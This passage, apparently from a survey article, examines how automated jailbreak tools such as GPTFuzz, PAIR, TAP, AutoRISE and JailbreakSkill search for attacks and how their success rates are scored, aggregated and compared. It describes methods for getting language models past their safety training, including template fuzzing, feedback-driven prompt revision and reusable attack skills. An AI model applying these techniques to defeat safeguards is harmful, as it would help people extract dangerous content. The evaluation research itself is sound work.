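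The papers also count calls differently. *TurboFuzzLLM* divides all target calls by the number of goals broken, which gives 73 for GPTFuzz and 20 for the new tool on GPT-4o. When a run uses its whole budget, this number adds almost no information beyond the ASR, since 4,000 calls divided by GPTFuzz's 56 broken goals is 71. Gong and colleagues average only over the goals that a tool broke. By that measure, AutoDAN needed 1.00 call on Llama-2-7B, where it broke 4% of the goals. PAPILLON averaged 27 calls on GPT-4, but if each failed goal used all 100 allowed calls, the total per success was about 52.

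### A prompt for one goal, or a template for many

A search for goal-specific prompts measures whether an attacker with a certain budget can get a particular request answered. A test of a finished template measures whether text that someone has already found, and perhaps posted online, works on other requests. Both results are called ASR. (*Template* has yet another meaning in *TEMPLATEFUZZ* (2026), a fuzzer that alters the formatting around a conversation, such as the markers that show who is speaking.)

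*TurboFuzzLLM* reused the templates from its GPT-4o search on 100 goals from another benchmark, without further fuzzing. The best single template succeeded on 69% of the goals, at least one of the best five succeeded on 92%, and at least one of the full set succeeded on 97%. The 69% figure applies to someone who copies one template and uses it once per request, while the 97% figure applies to someone who has the whole collection and keeps trying.

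PAPILLON's 80% on GPT-4 is its success rate when allowed up to 100 calls per goal. Gong and colleagues also tested whether its prompts work on other models. Prompts made for GPT-4 succeeded 66% of the time on GPT-3.5 but only 2% on Llama-2-7B. These two rates measure transfer to new models, so they can't be compared with a template's success rate on new goals.

A developer can also use successful attack prompts as training data. *TurboFuzzLLM* fine-tuned Gemma 7B, an open Google model, on 1,171 of them paired with safe answers. The old templates' combined ASR then fell from 100% to 35%, but 971 of the training prompts came from the same templates and goals as this test, so most of the test overlapped with the training data. A fresh search, which could create new templates, succeeded on 26% of the 200 HarmBench goals, down from 100%. This is better evidence that the training helped, though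 the training data included those goals too.

### Three tools on the same model

The PAPILLON and TurboFuzzLLM developers each compared their own tool with GPTFuzz. In *Comparative Analysis of Automated Red Teaming in LLMs*, written for a student research workshop at the Brazilian security symposium SBSeg, Martignago, Pagliuso Neto and Miers (2026) compared GPTFuzz, PAPILLON and AttnGCG, none of which they had developed. AttnGCG is a version of GCG that also pushes the model to pay more attention to the suffix. They tested the tools against Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 18 goals from HarmBench, three from each of six categories. Each tool had 500 iterations per goal, and LlamaGuard-3, a safety classifier, was the final judge.

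| Tool | Goals broken (of 18) | Time | Target calls | Tokens used by other models | Cost of those tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnGCG | 1 (6%) | 6 h 26 min | – | – | – |
| GPTFuzz | 15 (83%) | 3 h 9 min | 9,000 | 988,160 | $0.47 |
| PAPILLON | 4 (22%) | 5 h 47 min | 6,600 | 3,788,181 | $2.70 |

AttnGCG had no model fees, but it needed up to 41.6 GB of graphics memory. For each goal on which the attack succeeded, model fees were about 3 cents for GPTFuzz and about 68 cents for PAPILLON. GPTFuzz tries one template on all 18 goals, whereas PAPILLON needs a new one for each goal, which adds fees. PAPILLON also shows the goal to its mutator, GPT-3.5, which sometimes refused. A newer model, GPT-4o-mini, refused much more often.

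Martignago and colleagues warn that a single goal could change the ranking. That warning is too cautious about GPTFuzz's lead, since chance alone would rarely produce 15 successes against PAPILLON's 4. The difference between PAPILLON and AttnGCG, which had 1 success, could easily be luck.

The larger problem is that GPTFuzz had more chances to pass the final judge, LlamaGuard-3. The judge could examine every response that GPTFuzz's own classifier had accepted, and one confirmed success was enough. For PAPILLON, it examined only the best attempt for each goal, and for AttnGCG, only the response to the final suffix. GPTFuzz therefore also had more chances to benefit from a mistake by the judge, and nobody checked the judge's verdicts by hand.

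The call counts suggest that this affected at least one goal. PAPILLON used 2,400 fewer calls than its budget allowed, which Martignago and colleagues attribute to its stopping after a success. If they are right, PAPILLON must have stopped early on at least five goals, because stopping early saves at most 499 calls per goal. LlamaGuard-3, the final judge, confirmed success on only four, so on at least one goal PAPILLON would have stopped at a response that the judge rejected, while GPTFuzz could have offered another.

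Martignago and colleagues suggest that PAPILLON did worse than in its original paper partly because Llama 3.1 is harder to jailbreak than older models. Gohil's results suggest otherwise: JBFuzz achieved all 100 goals on the same Llama 3.1 model but only 91 on Llama-2-7B. Martignago and colleagues' other explanation seems more plausible: GPTFuzz started from 25 human-written templates that may already have worked. They didn't report a run with those templates alone, so we can't tell how much of GPTFuzz's 83% came from the search.

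### GPTFuzz in testing toolkits

The same uncertainty arises when GPTFuzz is one attack in a larger toolkit. The documentation for PandaGuard's *gptfuzzer_attack* package describes an attack that replaces the user's message with a "pre-formulated attack prompt", which sounds like replaying a finished template. But the package also has modules for fuzzing, mutation and selection, and its settings include starting seeds and a model that detects successful jailbreaks, all of which a full search would need. The documentation doesn't make clear which one runs by default. Logs from a run would show this, because a full search creates new templates and adapts to the target model's answers, while a replay sends text that existed before the test began. A low ASR from a replay may only mean that the developer has trained the model against those templates.

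## How do adaptive attacks use a model's scores?

A replayed template is a fixed attack because the target model's answers don't affect later prompts. An attack is *adaptive* if each new prompt depends on earlier responses, or if the attacker designed it for a particular defence. GPTFuzz adapts its choice of template to earlier responses. PAIR and its successors go further by giving the responses and their scores to a model that writes the next prompt.

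An adaptive tool can also be used as a fixed attack. Chao and colleagues tested PAIR against SmoothLLM, a defence that randomly alters copies of each prompt, by running PAIR on undefended models and then sending the finished prompts to the defended ones. PAIR's success rate fell from 88% to 39% on Vicuna-13B and from 51% to 10% on GPT-3.5, but PAIR never adjusted its prompts in response to the defence. Nasr and colleagues reported in October 2025 that defences tested only against fixed attacks can look stronger than they are.

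*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) ran its search directly against the defended system. Its tool, TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), attacked models protected by Llama Guard, a classifier that replaced unsafe answers with a refusal. On the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, TAP succeeded on 96% of goals with the filter and 94% without it, but the filter raised the number of calls to the target from 16 to 50 per goal. On Claude 3 Opus, the success rate fell too, from 60% to 44%. SmoothLLM and Llama Guard work differently, so these tests don't measure how much an attacker gains by adapting, but they do show that a defence can make an attack need more calls without lowering its success rate.

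### PAIR: revising a prompt after each failure

PAIR's N parallel conversations, or *streams*, each produce up to K prompts, as follows:

1. The attacker model receives the goal and one of three sets of standing instructions, and writes a prompt.
2. The target model answers that prompt alone, without seeing any earlier ones.
3. The search scorer rates the response.
4. If the attempt failed, the attacker model sees the response and the score. It writes a short assessment of what to change, and then a new prompt.

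The search stops early if the scorer accepts a response.

In PAIR, the attacker model's instructions describe a score from 1 to 10. When GPT-4 is the scorer, a response must score 10 to count as a success, so lower scores serve only as feedback. A prompt that moves the score from 2 to 6 has apparently brought the attacker closer. In the July 2024 version of their paper, Chao and colleagues instead used Llama Guard as the scorer, which only labels a response safe or unsafe. The feedback then shows that a prompt failed but not by how much. PAIR results can therefore come from two different kinds of feedback.

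Feedback may matter less to PAIR than its description suggests. With 30 streams of three prompts each, the attacker model writes 30 of the 90 prompts before it has seen any response, and it can use feedback to revise the prompt only twice in each stream. Chao and colleagues found that successes were most likely on the first or second prompt of a stream, with diminishing returns after that. Some of PAIR's success must come from trying many different opening prompts, and a run with 90 opening prompts and no feedback would show how much.

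### TAP: branching and pruning

Mehrotra and colleagues noticed two weaknesses in PAIR. Many streams began with nearly the same idea, probably because they all started from the same instructions. Most prompts also drifted from the goal, so even a full answer would have been useless. Drift tended to persist, because an attacker model with an off-topic prompt in its conversation was more likely to write another.

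In each round of TAP, the attacker model writes several revisions of each remaining prompt. The scorer checks whether each revision still asks for the same thing as the goal, and TAP discards those that don't. The target model answers the rest, and the scorer rates the answers from 1 to 10. If an answer scores 10, the search ends. Otherwise, TAP keeps the highest-scoring prompts, up to a fixed number, and begins another round. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) describes this as a beam search, a standard method that keeps a limited number of the best candidates at each step.

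For example, suppose TAP writes four revisions of each prompt and keeps at most two prompts per round. In the first round, the attacker model writes four prompts and the scorer rejects one as off-topic. The target model's answers to the other three score 2, 5 and 7, and TAP keeps the prompts whose answers scored 5 and 7. In the second round, the attacker model writes four revisions of each, and the scorer rejects three of the eight as off-topic. The target model starts on the remaining five, and its fourth answer, the seventh overall, scores 10.

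| Call | Round 1 | Round 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker model writes a prompt | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Scorer checks the topic | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Target model answers | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Scorer rates the answer | 3 | 4 | 7 |

The search made 7 target calls but 38 model calls in all. PAIR makes one attacker call, one target call and one scorer call for each prompt, so it would have made 21 calls in total with 7 target calls. When Mehrotra and colleagues report that TAP needs fewer queries than PAIR, they count only target calls. That is the right count for an attacker who fears the provider will notice and block the account. For someone who also pays for the other models, the saving may be smaller or disappear. With GPT-4 as the scorer, TAP cost less than $3 per goal.

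In their main experiments, Mehrotra and colleagues let TAP write four revisions of each prompt, keep ten prompts and run for ten rounds, which allows at most 400 target calls. Using 50 goals and the June 2023 version of GPT-4, TAP succeeded on 90% with an average of 29 target calls, and PAIR on 60% with an average of 40. PAIR was evidently limited to 60 calls, since it averaged exactly 60 on Llama-2-7B, where it succeeded on no goals. The lower limit matters little on models where TAP averaged fewer than 30 calls. But on Claude 3 Opus, TAP averaged 116 calls and PAIR 55, and the extra calls could explain a good part of TAP's lead (60% to 24%).

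Mehrotra and colleagues also tested TAP on GPT-4 Turbo with parts removed. Allowing only one revision per prompt lowered the success rate from 84% to 48%, too large a drop to be chance on 50 goals. Removing the topic check lowered it from 84% to 72% and raised the average number of target calls from 23 to 55. The 12-point drop is weaker evidence because it amounts to six goals, but a plausible explanation is that off-topic prompts can fill the ten places TAP keeps and push out prompts that still address the goal.

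### What a graded score adds

In principle, graded scores can guide the search. With scores from 1 to 10, TAP can keep the failed prompts that came closest to succeeding. If every failed prompt got the same score, it would have to choose arbitrarily which ten to keep.

Mehrotra and colleagues tested this by replacing the ten-point scale with a yes/no verdict from the same scorer. On GPT-4 Turbo, the success rate was 86% with yes/no verdicts and 84% with graded scores, a difference of one goal in 50. The average number of target calls was also almost the same, so the grades had no measurable benefit in this test.

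The settings may explain why. TAP keeps up to ten prompts per round, and the first round produces only four, so it can't discard any by score. It can first do so after the second round at the earliest, when the target model may have answered up to 20 prompts. The average search on GPT-4 Turbo took 23 target calls, including failed searches, so many successful searches had probably finished before the ranking affected them. The attacker model also reads the target's response, so it can easily tell an outright refusal from a partial answer without a score.

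Graded scores could matter more on a resistant model, where searches run longer, or in a tool that uses scores to choose among strategies. But the result on GPT-4 Turbo shows that a finer scale doesn't necessarily make an attack stronger.

### When the scorer is wrong

The scorer's accuracy made a much larger difference. When Mehrotra and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 as TAP's search scorer, the success rate on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 4%. GPT-3.5 rated worthless answers as successes, so TAP stopped after an average of only 4.4 calls to the target. A scorer that only checked for refusal phrases also gave a 4% success rate.

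These low figures are visible only because GPT-4 remained the final judge. If GPT-3.5 had also been the final judge, TAP would presumably have reported success on nearly every goal after about one round, and the attack with the least competent scorer would have appeared the strongest. This is the clearest reason to use a final judge other than the search scorer.

A more accurate scorer reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a search doesn't produce a random sample of responses. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with human labels on 100 responses. Llama Guard wrongly labelled 7% of the failed responses as successes, and GPT-4 wrongly labelled 16%. If Llama Guard's 7% error rate applied to all failed responses, 90 failed attempts would almost always include at least one false success. Yet PAIR made up to 90 attempts at each of 100 goals on Claude 2.1, and Llama Guard labelled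 none of them as successes. Its errors must therefore be rare on plain refusals and more common on borderline answers, such as those that adopt a harmful tone but provide little substance. A search guided by the score moves away from plain refusals and towards these borderline answers.

Mehrotra and colleagues labelled the responses from their main experiments themselves, without knowing which method had produced each one.

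| Target model | TAP, judged by GPT-4 | TAP, judged by people | PAIR, judged by GPT-4 | PAIR, judged by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 90% | 74% | 60% | 60% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84% | 76% | 44% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 88% | 78% | 62% |
| PaLM 2 | 98% | 70% | 86% | 62% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 42% | 24% | 22% |

When people judge the answers, TAP still leads PAIR on every model in the table, but its lead on GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo is less than half what it is when GPT-4 judges. Across all nine target models, the average lead falls from about 20 points to 13. Perhaps TAP benefits more from GPT-4's mistakes because it relies on the scorer for more decisions, but the samples are too small to be sure. On GPT-4 Turbo, people also found more PAIR successes than the GPT-4 judge did, possibly because an answer that scored 9 counted as a failure. That is hard to reconcile with the 0% false negative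 rate that Mehrotra and colleagues report for GPT-4 as a judge.

A separate final judge improves the measurement but doesn't improve the search. With Llama Guard as its scorer, TAP had a success rate of only 26% on GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, even though it made more than three times as many target calls as it did with a better scorer. The rate fell because the scorer was worse, not because the target was safer, so someone who read only the 26% might draw the wrong conclusion about the target. A second judge also doesn't help much if it makes the same mistakes as the first, which is a real risk when both are versions of one model or follow the same instructions.

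### Attackers that carry strategies over

PAIR and TAP start from scratch on each goal. Several tools published in 2026 apply what they learn from one goal to later ones, so their scores guide attacks on those later goals as well as the next prompt.

In AutoRISE, a coding agent (a language model that edits and runs programs) rewrites the program that generates the attacks. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that learns which combinations of harmful request and known tactic to give to an attacker model. *JailbreakSkill* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps a library of written attack procedures, or skills, and adds to it when the existing ones fail.

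| Tool | Search scorer | Final judge | Success in the main comparison with other methods | Budget | Check against human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRISE | Three models voting, plus measures of variety and coverage | The same three models | A harmful answer to a finished prompt | 36 or 150 cycles, $116 in total for the two runs | 1,100 responses from other datasets |
| Adaptive Instruction Composition | Llama Guard 2 | HarmBench's classifier | At least one success in 150 attempts at a goal | 10,000 training attempts, then up to 150 per goal | None in the main text |
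| JailbreakSkill | GPT-4o, scoring 1 to 5 | GPT-4o | At least one score of 5 within 10 or 30 target calls | 10 target calls per goal, then up to 20 more | None in the main text |

#### AutoRISE

Gautam and colleagues run each version of the attack program for 300 seconds and give it a single score. The share of successful attempts contributes 60% of the score. Four other measures contribute 10% each: how varied the prompts are, how much they differ from recent ones, how many harm categories have at least three successes, and how many target models have at least one success. The agent keeps an edit if the score rises and otherwise undoes it. An edit that raised the success rate by 2 points but lost one of the eight harm categories would slightly lower the score, so the agent would reject it. The four smaller measures make it harder for the search to settle on a single trick.

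Besides the score, the agent can read sample responses, the success rate of each technique and the judges' reasons, and it keeps notes on what it has tried. In a test on GPT-4.1, Gautam and colleagues varied what the agent was allowed to change. Over the last part of each 30-cycle run, an average of 46% of attempts succeeded when it could only adjust numerical settings, 64% when it could also add new templates, and 79% when it could rewrite the whole program. All three versions of the agent could also change how often they tried each harm category, so part of any rise in success may come from trying easier categories more often.

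The three judges are GPT-5.2, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and an attempt succeeds if at least two of them accept it. Using models from different companies should reduce the chance that they share a mistake. But the same three judges guide the search and determine the published results, and all three are among the target models, so each judges its own answers. The panel matched the human labels on about 90% of the 1,100 labelled responses. Those responses came from existing datasets, however, not from an agent that had spent up to 150 cycles searching for attempts these judges would accept.

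The headline gain of 17 points measures how well a fixed set of prompts transfers to new models, with no further adaptation. Gautam and colleagues took 200 successful prompts from the finished search and sent them, unchanged, to five models that the agent had not attacked. The prompts succeeded 40% of the time on average, compared with 23% for the best rival set, which they also sent unchanged. Most of the lead comes from GPT-4.1 mini, where the rates were 88% and 37%. The agent had developed its prompts on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which are also OpenAI models. Without GPT-4.1 mini, the averages are 28% and 19.5%, and the lead is about half as large.

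Successful attacks were also hard to repeat. A second run, against two models that were more resistant, GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, produced another 200 prompts that had each succeeded on at least one of them during the search. In three later tests, these prompts succeeded on average 12% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 27% on o4-mini. Some of the drop is expected, because prompts that had worked on only one model were now tested on both. But Gautam and colleagues also found that individual prompts often failed when replayed, which they attribute to randomness in the models' answers.

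#### Adaptive Instruction Composition

Zymet and colleagues use about 50,000 harmful requests and 13,000 tactics collected by other researchers. For each attempt, a small neural network compares 500 random combinations of these and picks one, which the attacker model turns into a prompt. The network is then trained on Llama Guard 2's assessment of the response. Unlike AutoRISE's reward, this one has no term for diversity. Variety comes from a setting that controls how readily the network picks combinations with uncertain outcomes, and from a ban on reusing combinations that have already succeeded.

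They compared a cautious and an aggressive setting with random choice, using 10,000 attempts each on Llama-3-70B.

| Method | Successful attempts | Different requests among the successes |
|---|---|---|
| Random combinations | 876 (9%) | 864 |
| Network that explores more | 1,552 (16%) | 1,321 |
| Network that exploits more | 4,500 (45%) | 1,052 |

The aggressive network had almost three times as many successes as the exploring one but covered fewer distinct requests, because it returned to each successful request about four times on average. A developer collecting varied examples for safety training might well prefer the exploring network, despite its 16% success rate.

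The network also chooses which harmful request to make, so it can raise its success rate by learning which requests the target model rarely refuses. Zymet and colleagues found that the aggressive version did narrow its range of requests, so the 45% and the 9% come from tasks of different difficulty.

Zymet and colleagues also ran a HarmBench test with 400 fixed goals, in which the trained network selected only the tactic and had up to 150 attempts per goal. A classifier separate from the search scorer judged the responses. The tool succeeded on 93.4% of the goals on Llama-3-70B. For comparison, they list TAP at 24.4% and PAIR at 21.5%, but they copied those figures from another paper instead of running the methods themselves.

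The paper doesn't report how random combinations perform with the same 150 attempts, which would show what the network's training contributed. If the attempts were independent, a 2% chance of success on each would be enough to succeed on a goal 95% of the time within 150 attempts. The 150 also excludes the 10,000 training attempts on the same target model.

#### JailbreakSkill

Wen and colleagues start with 16 skills. For each goal, a planner picks the skill with the best record on that category of harm, after adding a bonus for skills it has rarely tried. GPTFuzz chooses templates in a similar way. GPT-4o scores each response from 1 to 5. Only a 5 counts as a success, but the planner uses the average of all the scores, so a skill that regularly earns a 4 still ranks near the top.

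This is better evidence than the TAP experiment that scores help. With at most ten target calls per goal, the planner's success rate across eight target models averaged 72% on one set of goals (AdvBench) and 68% on another (HarmBench). Wen and colleagues estimate that using the same skills in random order would have achieved 64% and 61%. They didn't test a planner that learned only from successes and failures, so the advantage comes from keeping a record, but not necessarily from the five-point scale.

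TAP, with the same limit of ten target calls, reached 71% and 55%. This low limit favors JailbreakSkill, because its planner uses lessons from hundreds of earlier goals for each new one, while TAP starts with none. Under its original settings, TAP also could not have discarded any prompts by score within ten calls.

In a second stage, the tool examines the goals it failed to break, writes new skills for them and makes up to 20 more target calls per goal. Across the five models used in this stage, the average success rate on AdvBench was 56.7% before the new skills and 74.2% after them. On HarmBench it went up by 13.4 points, to 67.9%. Wen and colleagues credit the new skills, but extra attempts could account for much of the average gain, because the rival methods also improved when their limit rose from 10 to 30 calls. On the same five models, TAP gained about 12 points on AdvBench and 11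 on HarmBench. ReNeLLM, which rewrites a request and places it inside another task, gained about 16 and 18, so it improved more than JailbreakSkill did on HarmBench.

The exception is GPT-5.4, on which JailbreakSkill's AdvBench success rate rose from 14% to 62.5%, while no rival gained more than about 16 points. The new skills do seem to have helped against that model. Wen and colleagues also tried seven of the most productive new skills, each with a single attempt, on goals that had not been used to create them. The skills' success rate averaged 36% on the models the tool had written them for, and 26% on GLM 5.2, an open model the tool had not used to develop any of the seven.

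One of those skills succeeded on 3% of the AdvBench goals on GLM 5.2, since almost none of the responses earned a 5. But 57 of the 67 responses scored 3 or 4, and they averaged 0.74 out of 1 on a separate measure of how specific and convincing the answers were. The planner would treat that skill as promising, even though the published success rate counts nearly all of its responses as failures.

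## What exactly does an attack success rate count?

Once a judge has marked each response as a success or a failure, researchers still have to turn the marks into a percentage, and they do this in several ways. Suppose a tool tries three templates once each on four goals, with these results:

| | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | Goal 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | success | success | – | – |
| T2 | – | success | – | – |
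| T3 | – | – | success | – |

A paper could truthfully report an ASR of 25%, 33%, 50% or 75% from this table. In the formulas below, n is the number of goals, K is the number of attempts at each goal, and s(i, k) is 1 if attempt k at goal i succeeded and 0 if it failed. In the table, the three attempts at each goal use different templates, but attempts could also be K responses to one prompt.

| Rate | Formula | In the example |
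|---|---|---|
| One-shot rate, with T2 fixed in advance | Σᵢ s(i, T2) / n | 1/4 = 25% |
| Per-attempt rate | Σᵢ Σₖ s(i, k) / (n · K) | 4/12 = 33% |
| Best-template rate | maxₖ [ Σᵢ s(i, k) / n ] | 2/4 = 50% |
| Any-of-K rate | Σᵢ [ maxₖ s(i, k) ] / n | 3/4 = 75% |
| Success within b calls | Σᵢ [ max over k ≤ b of s(i, k) ] / n | depends on the order |

The best-template and any-of-K rates differ only in the order of two operations. The best-template rate averages each template's results over the goals and then takes the maximum, so it reflects the results of a single template. The any-of-K rate takes the maximum for each goal before averaging, which lets different templates succeed on different goals. When every template is tried on every goal, the any-of-K rate is at least as high as the best-template rate, which is at least as high as the per-attempt rate.

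T1's 50% also depends on choosing T1 after seeing the results. If the researchers had picked it using goals 1 and 2 alone, it would have scored 0% on goals 3 and 4. GPTFuzz's multi-goal experiment has the same weakness, because Yu and colleagues scored the best template on the same goals that had guided the search.

### Success within a budget

In the example, the order T1, T2, T3 gives a success rate of 50% after one call per goal, 50% after two and 75% after three. The order T2, T3, T1 gives 25%, 50% and 75%, so an attacker who can make only one call per goal does better with the first order. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), which concerns attacks on AI agents, uses a method from survival analysis for this situation. It treats the first success as an event in time and measures the area under the curve of successes so far.

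*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines ASR@B as the attack success rate within a budget of B calls to the target model, and plots it for budgets up to 100. On Llama 3.1 8B, with 200 HarmBench goals, TAP succeeded on 60.5% of goals within five calls, compared with 43.5% for Best-of-N Jailbreaking. Within 100 calls, Best-of-N was ahead, with 96.0% to TAP's 91.5%. The 34-goal gap at five calls is unlikely to be due to chance, but the nine-goal gap at 100 calls might be. Either way, reporting only one of these budgets would hide how much the comparison depends on the number of calls allowed.

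Giving attacks the same number of target calls helps compare them with each other, but not with attacks that had a different number. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, sort attacks into groups and give every attack in a group the same number of calls, so an attack with more variants gets fewer repetitions of each. The budgets range from 5 calls per goal in some groups to 80 in another. Averaged over six models, a template attack that constrains the style of the answer scored 49.5% with 5 calls per goal, and GPTFuzz scored 49.2% with 80. Luo and Han select attacks only within each group, so they don't treat this as a tie, but a reader who skims the averages easily could.

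Most search tools also stop working on a goal after its first success, which Nguyen and colleagues allow for in their formula for the any-of-K rate. Stopping early doesn't change that rate, but it makes the other rates hard to recover from the logs. In the example, a tool that tried T1, T2 and T3 in order and stopped at each success would make 8 calls instead of 12. Three of the 8 would succeed, or 38%, against a true per-attempt rate of 33%. T2 would look useless because the tool would never try it on goal 2, the only goal T2 breaks. T3 would succeed in one of two tries and look as good as T1.

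### The same arithmetic in a real experiment

In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) ran PAIR on Mistral-7B, an open model, with 100 HarmBench goals. They tested each of PAIR's three sets of instructions for the attacker model separately, with one conversation per goal.

| Instructions | One round | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Roleplay | 19% | 53% |
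| Logical appeal | 17% | 55% |
| Authority endorsement | 24% | 69% |
| Average of the three | 20% | 59% |
| At least one of the three | 48% | 88% |

With one round, "PAIR's success rate" could be 20%, 24% or 48%. Maple and colleagues conclude that the three sets of instructions are complementary, meaning that they break different goals, but the results don't quite establish that. If the three succeeded independently, at least one would succeed on 1 − 0.81 × 0.83 × 0.76, or 49%, of the goals, which is close to the observed 48%. Running the same instructions three times might have produced a similar gain, provided the attacker or target model generates text with some randomness. Maple and colleagues used a single conversation to exclude repeated sampling, but counting a success under any of the three sets of instructions reintroduces some of it.

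They recommend reporting the success rate of the best setting, the average over all settings, and the share of goals for which at least one setting succeeds. They also propose measuring how atypical the best setting is by subtracting the average rate from the best rate and dividing the result by the best rate. For PAIR on Mistral-7B, the best rate is 69% and the average over all nine combinations of instructions and rounds is 39.7%, so this measure is 0.425.

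The average success rate across settings depends on which settings the researchers include. For bijection learning, an attack that teaches the target model an invented encoding, Maple and colleagues tried 36 settings on Mistral-7B. The best broke 81% of the goals, the average was 16%, and together they broke all 100 goals. Fifteen settings broke nothing, and without them the average would be 27%, though the attack would be just as dangerous. The average describes a typical result only if there is reason to think attackers would choose settings in the proportions tested. The best rate and the combined rate don't depend on those proportions, though both can rise as researchers add settings.

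### What "Top-1" means

In their work on GPTFuzz, Yu and colleagues use "Top-1 ASR" for the best-template rate, which would be 50% in the example. *TEMPLATEFUZZ* does the same. Chouldechova and colleagues use "Top-1" for the any-of-K rate, which would be 75%. Luo and Han call the any-of-N rate "top-N", so their top-1 rate allows just one attempt and would be 25% if that attempt used T2.

*JailbreakRadar* (2024), which compares 17 attack methods on eight models, uses a Top-1 success rate that is harder to classify. Its definition, judging the single most likely response to each attack prompt, suggests a one-shot rate, but methods that revise their prompts could make up to 50 revisions per goal, and for one method a goal counts as broken if any of 50 responses succeeds. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore read the paper's Top-1 as "at least one of about 50". This reading clearly fits the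 method with 50 responses. For PAIR and TAP it is an interpretation, because the definition does not specify which of the revised prompts reached the final judge.

The "@" notation also means different things in different papers. In He and colleagues' notation, ASR@5 means success within five calls to the target. In *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), it means a response scored 5 for harm on a scale from 0 to 5, and ASR@4 means a score of at least 4. *ContextualJailbreak* varies the number of attempts separately, from 10 to 100. A higher number after the "@" therefore makes success easier in He and colleagues' notation but harder in *ContextualJailbreak*.

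Chouldechova and colleagues suggest using "Top" when each goal can have its own attack and "Best" when one attack has to serve for all goals. That would help, but "Top-1" already has so many meanings that it still needs a formula or a sentence of explanation.

### What a rate estimates

Different formulas wouldn't matter much if they were different ways of estimating the same thing. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that they aren't. An ASR, in their account, is an estimate from a particular experiment, and the quantity it estimates is the probability that an attack succeeds under stated circumstances. Four choices fix that quantity:

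- The *success criterion* defines which responses count as harmful, as an ideal judge would apply it.
- The *goal distribution* is the whole population of harmful requests that the claim is about.
- The *attack conditions* cover what the attacker knows, can access and can spend.
- The *aggregation* is the rule for combining several attempts at a goal into one result.

Chouldechova and colleagues call the first three a probabilistic threat model. In an experiment, the final judge stands in for the success criterion and the test set for the goal distribution. If either is a poor substitute, it undermines *measurement validity*, their requirement that each rate accurately measure the quantity it is meant to measure. They also require *conceptual coherence* for a sound comparison, meaning that the two quantities are worth comparing at all.

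A precise definition of success can still be a bad one. Their example is a criterion that counts a response as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". A simple program could apply it without error, but the resulting rate would have nothing to do with safety.

Using the same procedure doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. If a developer trains a new version of a model on a benchmark's questions, its score will no longer mean the same thing as the old version's, even on an identical test. Conversely, someone measuring toxic speech in Canada would need different tools for English and French, but could compare the results if both tools applied the same definition.

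The goal distribution can distort comparisons between types of harm. In *JailbreakRadar*, attacks succeeded on average on 67% of requests about political activities and 34% of requests about terrorist content. This gap doesn't establish that models are more vulnerable to political misuse, because the researchers wrote or collected ten requests for each category without making them equally difficult. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate test in another. The political requests do seem to have been easier, since 86% of them succeeded without any attack, compared with 8% of those about terrorism. If both sets were samples of what users actually ask, the comparison would make more sense, because it would show how often each kind of harmful request succeeds in practice.

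### Generation Exploitation against GCG

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of an incoherent comparison involves Generation Exploitation, which Huang, Gupta and colleagues introduced in 2023. The method keeps the wording of the goal fixed and varies the settings that control how the model chooses its next word, such as *temperature*. A higher temperature makes the choice more random. On Llama 2 13B Chat, Huang and colleagues reported an ASR of 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG, and concluded that their method was more effective.

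For each goal, they tried 49 settings and collected eight responses with each, or 392 in total. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and a separate judge decided whether it was a success. For GCG, they ran 500 optimization steps per goal and generated one response, using the final suffix. The 89% is therefore close to an any-of-392 rate, and the 31% is a one-shot rate. (The 89% may be slightly below the true any-of-392 rate, because the scoring model could pick the wrong response. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment, letting the judge pick made only a modest difference.)

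An attack with 392 chances at each goal can break most goals even if each response is very unlikely to succeed. If every goal had the same 0.56% chance of success per response, and the responses were independent, 392 responses would break about 89% of the goals. The reported figure is consistent with a chance that low but doesn't establish it.

Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a closer comparison. GCG produces a suffix at each of its 500 steps, so one could take 392 of these, generate a response to each, and count the goal as broken if any response succeeds. If the last suffix and its original response were included, GCG's rate could not fall. It is hard to guess how much it would rise, because each step changes only one token and neighbouring suffixes are nearly identical. Another reasonable test would be to generate 392 responses to the final suffix, with some randomness in the sampling.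 Neither test would equalize the resources used, since GCG also needs access to the model's weights and a great deal of computation between responses.

One could also allow each method only one response. In Chouldechova and colleagues' rerun on the same model, a single response to an unchanged goal succeeded about 20% of the time at most settings. That is below GCG's 31%, but it only hints that the ranking might reverse, because the two figures come from separate experiments.

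Chouldechova and colleagues also used the rerun to test whether the settings themselves made the model more vulnerable, collecting 49 responses per goal at every setting for the same 100 goals. On the 13B model, the one-shot rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the any-of-49 rate climbed as the settings became more random. At most settings, about the same share of responses succeeded, but the successes were spread over more goals as randomness increased.

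Two temperatures can give the same one-shot success rate but different rates over repeated attempts. Suppose a test has two goals. At a low temperature, the model answers goal A 40% of the time and never answers goal B. At a higher temperature, it answers A 30% of the time and B 10% of the time. The one-shot rate, averaged over both goals, is 20% at either temperature. But with 49 independent attempts per goal, the model answers only A at the low temperature, for an any-of-49 rate of 50%, while at the higher temperature it almost certainly answers both.

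Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that the gains came from combining random settings with many attempts, not from the settings alone. The results for the 13B model fit this conclusion well. On the 7B model, the one-shot rate rose more clearly with temperature, so the settings alone probably had some effect there.

### Which rate suits which attacker

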